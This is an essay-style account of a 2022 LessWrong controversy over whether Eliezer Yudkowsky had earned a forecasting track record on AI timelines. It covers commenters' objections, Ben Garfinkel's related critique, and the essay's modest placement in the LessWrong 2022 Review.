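Jotto999 had the stronger argument about dates. Musk's example shows that a person can be very good at building things and bad at predicting when they will be ready, and Yudkowsky's tweets were about timing. But Yudkowsky recognised the importance of AI early, which is evidence of good judgement on a different question. The commenter adamShimi made this point against the essay's comparison with a financial pundit. Everyone knows that recessions happen, so predicting one is easy, whereas hardly anyone took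 the risks of AI seriously when Yudkowsky began to warn about them. The reasoning that makes the Metaculus prediction nearly worthless also makes a correct prediction worth much more when few others would have made it. Jotto999 agreed that Yudkowsky's early warning was impressive, but would not call it an informative forecasting record.

Some old predictions are too weak even for this kind of credit. The user RHollerith recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party in March 2005 that an AI beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards AGI. RHollerith counted this as a success because progress did speed up around the time of AlphaGo. Jotto999 thought the prediction had essentially no content, since nobody can score whether an event was "a sign of real progress". RHollerith had also never written the remark down before 2022.

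Rob Bensinger defended making small updates based on predictions without numbers. In December 2021 Yudkowsky had indicated a median well before 2050, and Metaculus had then moved from 2052 to 2035. Bensinger said this made him trust Yudkowsky slightly more. He agreed that Yudkowsky should not get much public credit, because Yudkowsky had never said how far off he thought Metaculus was. But Bensinger argued that nearly everything people know comes from small updates and from asking how well an idea fits what they have already seen. Someone who trusted only pre-registered predictions would have to disregard a lifetime of experience. He supported giving pre-registered predictions extra weight, as a guard against hindsight and lying, and objected only to a taboo on drawing conclusions from anything else.

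Bensinger's reply is the strongest, and it conflicts with little in the essay. Jotto999 asked what it takes to earn a reputation as a forecaster, which depends on what other people can verify. Bensinger was describing how a person should form beliefs. Fitting an idea to past evidence is indispensable for that, but an outsider can't tell a good fit from a clever excuse, as the scoring of the Hanson debate showed.

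Two commenters doubted that Yudkowsky could have given a useful forecast even if he had tried. adamShimi thought Yudkowsky had enough evidence to be pessimistic but too little to name a year. Jotto999 replied that a wide probability curve would do, and that staying vague was "the real epistemic sin". adamShimi then argued that some beliefs are too complicated to turn into a curve. Such beliefs might support a general conclusion but fit many different curves, and entering one curve would be like finding several solutions to an equation and calling one "the" solution.

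That may describe how people think, but it does not justify leaving out numbers. Someone whose beliefs fit many curves can still state a limit that holds for all of them, such as at least a 60% chance of AGI before 2040. Yudkowsky did this when he said his probability of an Olympiad gold medal was at least 16%.

Donald Hobson objected that forecasting questions are hard to word. He gave the example of someone in 1970 predicting that more future progress would come in computers than in rockets. Hobson argued that this person was clearly right, but that any precise test of the claim could have loopholes that defeat its spirit. Jotto999 suggested asking a basket of questions. A forecaster in 1970 could have predicted each industry's share of the economy, the number of people who would own a computer or fly in a rocket, and the fall in the cost of calculations compared with the cost of lifting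 a kilogram into space. Computers would have won on all of these, so Hobson's example supports Jotto999's position fairly well. But such measures are easier to choose now that everyone knows what progress in computers looked like. AGI has no agreed measures yet, and Jotto999 admitted that people had struggled for years to write good questions about it.

Elizabeth van Nostrand, whose comments Bensinger passed on from a private chat, partly agreed with both sides. She thought that precise forecasting suits only a small share of problems, often not the most important ones, and that people can have valuable ideas without being good at it. But she also thought that precise forecasts are much harder to fake, and that it is a mistake to reward someone who makes vague predictions and takes credit for whatever happens. She added that an idea can be true and still too imprecise to be worth much. An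 investor who knows that a stock is overpriced can hardly profit without some idea of when the price will fall, and Yudkowsky's "well before 2050" had the same weakness.

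## Whether the criticism was fair, and how the LessWrong Review judged it

Several commenters who wanted clearer forecasts from Yudkowsky still thought Jotto999 had treated him unfairly. They objected to how the essay described his words and to the motives it attributed to him, and later to what they saw as a double standard.

### The wording of the charge

The essay originally said that Yudkowsky had "several times claimed" to have a great forecasting track record. After reading that line, Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to be annoyed by a tweet making that boast, but he found the quotations that followed much more reasonable. He thought anyone who only skimmed the opening would have come away with an unfairly low opinion of Yudkowsky.

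Kokotajlo used himself as an example of the difference. He believed his own AGI forecasts were better than a typical Metaculus user's, but he would not claim a better track record than Metaculus, because he hardly had one and expected to do worse on other subjects. He also thought it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over himself or Yudkowsky.

Jotto999 called this good feedback, crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied", but maintained that Yudkowsky's remarks to Christiano heavily implied the boast. "Implied" is fair, since Yudkowsky had presented his good calls as a record that Christiano lacked.

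MondSemmel said parts of the essay were written in bad faith. Jotto999 had written that Yudkowsky "dunks on the Metaculus predictors as 'excruciatingly predictable'", but in the tweet those words describe the directions people update in. MondSemmel read the tweet as a complaint about the steady drift of the forecasts. Jotto999 replied that people can insult a group without naming its members, and that the tweet implied other forecasters were neither sane nor self-respecting. MondSemmel eventually agreed that readers could take it as an insult and dropped the point.

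MondSemmel was right that Jotto999 had misapplied the phrase, but the accusation of bad faith is hard to support. Jotto999 printed the whole tweet directly under the description, which someone trying to mislead readers would be unlikely to do, and corrected the essay when critics found faults, including its omission of the bet with Christiano. Another user, Chris_Leong, also thought "bad faith" was too strong, since people usually don't notice their own inconsistencies. Yudkowsky himself complained that terms like "dunk" painted him in a negative light. But even Kokotajlo called him obnoxious and thought he was stroking his own ego by tweeting about Metaculus.

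### Whether anyone can score a forecast of extinction

In the essay, Jotto999 had also accused Yudkowsky of "blatant fearmongering". The example was Yudkowsky's post from that April, which had alarmed the forum by announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI, the research institute he founded, and treating extinction as nearly certain. MondSemmel cited a dictionary that defines fearmongering as deliberately frightening people when this is not necessary or reasonable. Jotto999 accepted the definition and agreed that not everyone would find Yudkowsky's warnings unreasonable. Whether the accusation was fair therefore depended on how large the danger was.

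Jotto999 thought that a 99% chance of extinction soon overstated the odds by a factor of about 1,000. A 99% probability means odds of 99 to 1, and dividing those by 1,000 gives odds of about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9%. That is far below Yudkowsky's figure, but it would still frighten a reasonable person, so "exaggeration" would have been a better word than "fearmongering".

Jotto999 relied on other forecasters for evidence. Most of those with good scores did not put the risk of extinction before 2200 as high as 25%, and most people who gave extreme figures had never shown they were calibrated. Jotto999 thought the subject probably wasn't that special, and gave little weight to forecasts about it from anyone who had not shown calibration.

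MondSemmel asked how anyone could know that calibrated forecasters were good at judging the risk of extinction. If they were too optimistic, nobody would be left to calculate their Brier scores, so survival alone doesn't prove that the risk was low. MondSemmel added that forecasters do worse on long-term questions and on probabilities below 1% or above 99%. Jotto999's argument would have convinced MondSemmel if it had been about the stock market, where better forecasters visibly make more money.

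For example, suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 99% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives, the first gets a log score of about −4.6 and the second about −0.01. If humanity dies out, the scores are reversed, but nobody is left to record them. The second forecaster therefore wins every comparison that anyone can make, even if the real risk was 50%.

MondSemmel's objection weakens the case against Yudkowsky's 99% but doesn't support the number, since Yudkowsky can't show that he is calibrated about extinction either. Scores can still test predictions about earlier developments, such as when AI will acquire a particular ability. Someone who kept getting those predictions wrong would be harder to trust about the outcome.

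### Whether Yudkowsky claimed to be the better forecaster

Rob Bensinger argued that Yudkowsky had claimed only that one Metaculus estimate was wrong, not that he could beat the site on arbitrary questions or foresee when AGI would arrive. Bensinger compared him to a physicist who disagrees with Metaculus about one technology that depends on physics. The physicist may have good reasons to disagree without being a good general forecaster.

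Jotto999 replied that this changed nothing, because Yudkowsky could still publish a better estimate, and doing so on a few questions would start a forecasting record.

Bensinger thought that request was fair, but different from what Jotto999 had been writing on Twitter. There Jotto999 had said that Yudkowsky was "conning people" whenever he claimed to have known that a development would come sooner than others thought. Jotto999 had also urged him to open a Metaculus profile, adding that if he turned out mediocre, "then he was conning people". Jotto999 told Bensinger that a confidence interval posted on any site would be a huge improvement, and that "conning" meant what a pundit does, which is different from lying. That is a strained use of the word, since a mediocre score would show that Yudkowsky had overestimated himself, which people often do sincerely.

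Bensinger had said that Christiano, unlike Yudkowsky, claimed to be unusually good at predicting AI, and that he had not shown Yudkowsky a big list of successes. Christiano called this unreasonable, because he had been responding to a long thread in which Yudkowsky disparaged him. In it Yudkowsky had said that people persuaded by a certain essay were the sort who fell for Hanson's arguments in 2008, and whom AlphaGo and GPT-3 then caught "flatfooted". Christiano also pointed to the subtitle of Yudkowsky's essay on AGI timelines, "The Trick That Never Works", in which Yudkowsky seemed to claim that the method he was criticising had a worse record than his own. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky had claimed many times to predict better than other people, and had used this as a reason to dismiss their arguments.

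Christiano's reply got 55 karma to Bensinger's 12, and his examples are better evidence than the tweets the essay mostly relied on. Bensinger's reading fits the tweets fairly well, since each concerns a single question, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky's habit of sorting people by whether events surprised them, especially since he had lost money betting against AlphaGo.

Eli Tyre suggested a distinction that would have avoided some of this. Someone who says "I happen to believe this, for reasons I can't fully share" isn't asking anyone else to agree, but someone who says that anybody who looks at the evidence should agree needs to present that evidence. Tyre thought members of the forum sometimes came across as arrogant because others mistook the first kind of claim for the second. But he gave Yudkowsky's tweet about the "empty string" as an example of the second kind, made without arguments.

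The commenter lc thought Christiano was right, but said the public drama was not increasing lc's respect for either man. Christiano agreed that he should probably stay out of such exchanges. He apologised to Yudkowsky and removed two insults from his comment.

Zack M. Davis thought the drama was useful. He compared Yudkowsky's position on the forum to that of a religious leader who describes himself as "always right". In 2008 this had seemed charming, because Yudkowsky was right about almost everything Davis could check. By 2022 Davis thought it intimidated people who had learned a lot from Yudkowsky into deferring to him even when he was obviously wrong. Davis therefore thought that people with enough standing to challenge Yudkowsky should do so in public, to remind everyone else that they could think for themselves. That is a good reason for someone like Christiano to speak up, though the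 criticism would have served this purpose as well without the insults.

### The charge of a double standard

The quarrel continued in June, after the researcher Ben Garfinkel published a longer critique, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), on the Effective Altruism Forum. Garfinkel argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has studied the subject for a long time. He had written most of the critique after the "Death With Dignity" post, and noted that it overlapped with Jotto999's essay.

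Two of Garfinkel's examples were fairly clear failures. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel's other examples were more debatable, such as Yudkowsky's confidence in the FOOM debate that a small team with little computing power could suddenly transform the world.

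Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He concluded only that the track record was "at best fairly mixed". In a footnote, he wrote that cherry-picking is normally bad, but that he hoped it was fair against someone who is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes.

Jotto999 shared Garfinkel's critique of Yudkowsky on Twitter without complaint, and Bensinger objected that this was inconsistent. Garfinkel had based his unfavourable verdict on predictions made in words, but Jotto999 had insisted that only scored forecasts counted when Yudkowsky cited the same kind of evidence as a good track record. Bensinger already disliked this narrow definition of a track record, which would exclude both Linus Pauling's achievements in chemistry and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C. But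 anyone who adopted it, Bensinger wrote, should apply it to failures as well as successes.

Jotto999 agreed that Garfinkel's post was not a forecasting track record either. But if critics could cite only scored forecasts, nobody could question a pundit who avoided making any. When someone without a scored record suggests he has anticipated events well, it is reasonable to point to things he said that look wrong. Jotto999 said the complaint of one-sidedness would make more sense if Yudkowsky or his community were less confident in his foresight.

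That answer is largely right, because it takes less evidence to cast doubt on a general claim than to establish one. The nanotechnology guess also had a deadline, so people can agree that it failed, which they can't do for most claims in the FOOM debate. But a few errors chosen by a critic can't show that Yudkowsky forecasts worse than other people. Jotto999's own standard requires enough forecasts to rule out cherry-picking, which Garfinkel had admitted to. Bensinger was right that people had started to use "track record" in two senses at once, and Jotto999 could have said so when sharing the post.

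The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo also argued, in a comment on Garfinkel's post, that judging people by their past errors favours those who say little, because nobody can compile a list of big mistakes by people who never make big claims. Ngo thought a mixed record came with breaking new ground, and wanted people to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously while allowing for his overconfidence. Garfinkel replied that being unusually innovative was separate from giving reliable probabilities. He later conceded that he had not adequately supported his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky, but he stood by the claim that Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

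Bensinger called Jotto999's clarified position "much more defensible", but they still disagreed about how much scores matter. Bensinger guessed that a hundred scored forecasts about narrow AI benchmarks would supply between 1% and 10% of the evidence about how well someone reasons about AGI, though he would give them more weight if someone predicted such results extremely well for years. He called Jotto999 a "Metaculus radical", citing a Twitter profile that read "Replace opinions with forecasts". He said almost nobody in the field followed that rule, so Jotto999 should argue for it openly instead of singling out Yudkowsky. Another user replied that Jotto999 had argued for it before, and that Yudkowsky was a natural target because of his high status and his claims to predict better than others.

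By then Jotto999 had stopped trying to persuade Bensinger, whom Jotto999 accused of repeated strawmanning. For example, Bensinger had paraphrased Jotto999 as saying that anybody who recorded a prediction somewhere other than Metaculus was "a con artist". Jotto999 had not said that, but had made a Metaculus profile the test of whether Yudkowsky was conning people, and so was partly responsible for the misreading.

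### The Review of 2022 posts

LessWrong's users returned to the essay more than a year later. Each winter they reconsider posts that are at least a year old and ask which ones proved valuable. *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, which announced that year's round, scheduled preliminary voting from 4 to 17 December 2023, reviews until 14 January 2024, and a final vote until the end of January.

A post needed two preliminary votes, positive or negative, to enter the second phase. One organiser argued that a negative vote was useful because it meant somebody thought the post was bad in a way that deserved attention. Another pointed out that the site still required two positive votes, and the first organiser planned to change this before reviewing began. Nomination is therefore weak evidence that anyone admired the essay, and even two positive votes would have been a low bar.

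One written review was enough to put a post into the final vote. LessWrong lists one review of Jotto999's essay, by the user Davidmanheim, who kept referring to the essay's main point. Davidmanheim wrote that almost none of people's confidence in predictions, even on LessWrong, is based on calibration data. Davidmanheim also argued that because experts forecast poorly, their expertise or arguments should not be enough to make people accept claims that forecasters implicitly dispute.

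But Davidmanheim thought the essay "focused far too much on Eliezer", since few people in the community had a significant forecasting record and most other communities were much worse. Bensinger had also complained that Jotto999 singled out Yudkowsky for something nearly everyone does. Bensinger took this as a sign that the standard was eccentric, while Davidmanheim wanted more people to meet it.

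The two-paragraph review doesn't test the essay's claims against anything that had happened since May 2022. *The LessWrong 2022 Review: Review Phase* had asked for new information and for specific occasions on which a post had helped someone. Davidmanheim gave neither, so the review records only one reader's considered opinion.

In the final vote, users could rate a post 1 for good, 4 for quite important or 9 for a crucial piece of intellectual progress, or give it a negative score. These ratings used 1, 10 and 45 points from a budget of 500, and anyone who exceeded the budget had all their votes weakened. Within that budget, a voter could give at most eleven 9s or fifty 4s, so strong support for one post left fewer points for the others.

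According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 363 of the 5,330 posts from 2022 reached the review phase and 168 reached the final vote. Jotto999's essay came 133rd of the 161 posts with a net positive score (it is listed as number 132 because the list starts at 0). That put it far outside the top 50, which the site features prominently. A post introducing a tool for practising forecasting on past events came 131st, and one on range and forecasting accuracy came 138th.

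Posts' ranks in the Review often didn't match their karma. The essay's result looks poor beside its 339 karma, but the post directly below it, "Clarifying AI X-risk", had 127, and several posts with about that much finished well above the essay. Karma accumulates as people react to a post, and many readers in May 2022 were reacting to a quarrel with the forum's founder. The Review asked a smaller group how important the post still seemed. Its 333 voters cast 5,007 votes, an average of about 30 per post, so a few people could have moved the essay several places.

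A low rank also doesn't show why people withheld their votes. Some may have rejected the argument, while others may have accepted it but found it too narrow, as Davidmanheim partly did. Voters did not generally dislike the idea that claims should be easy to check, since "Epistemic Legibility", a post in favour of it, came 16th.

Voters in the Review gave the top two places to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and his "Death With Dignity", which Jotto999 had called fearmongering. Their ranking shows how much his writing mattered to them, but not that they shared his forecast. They put Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" third.
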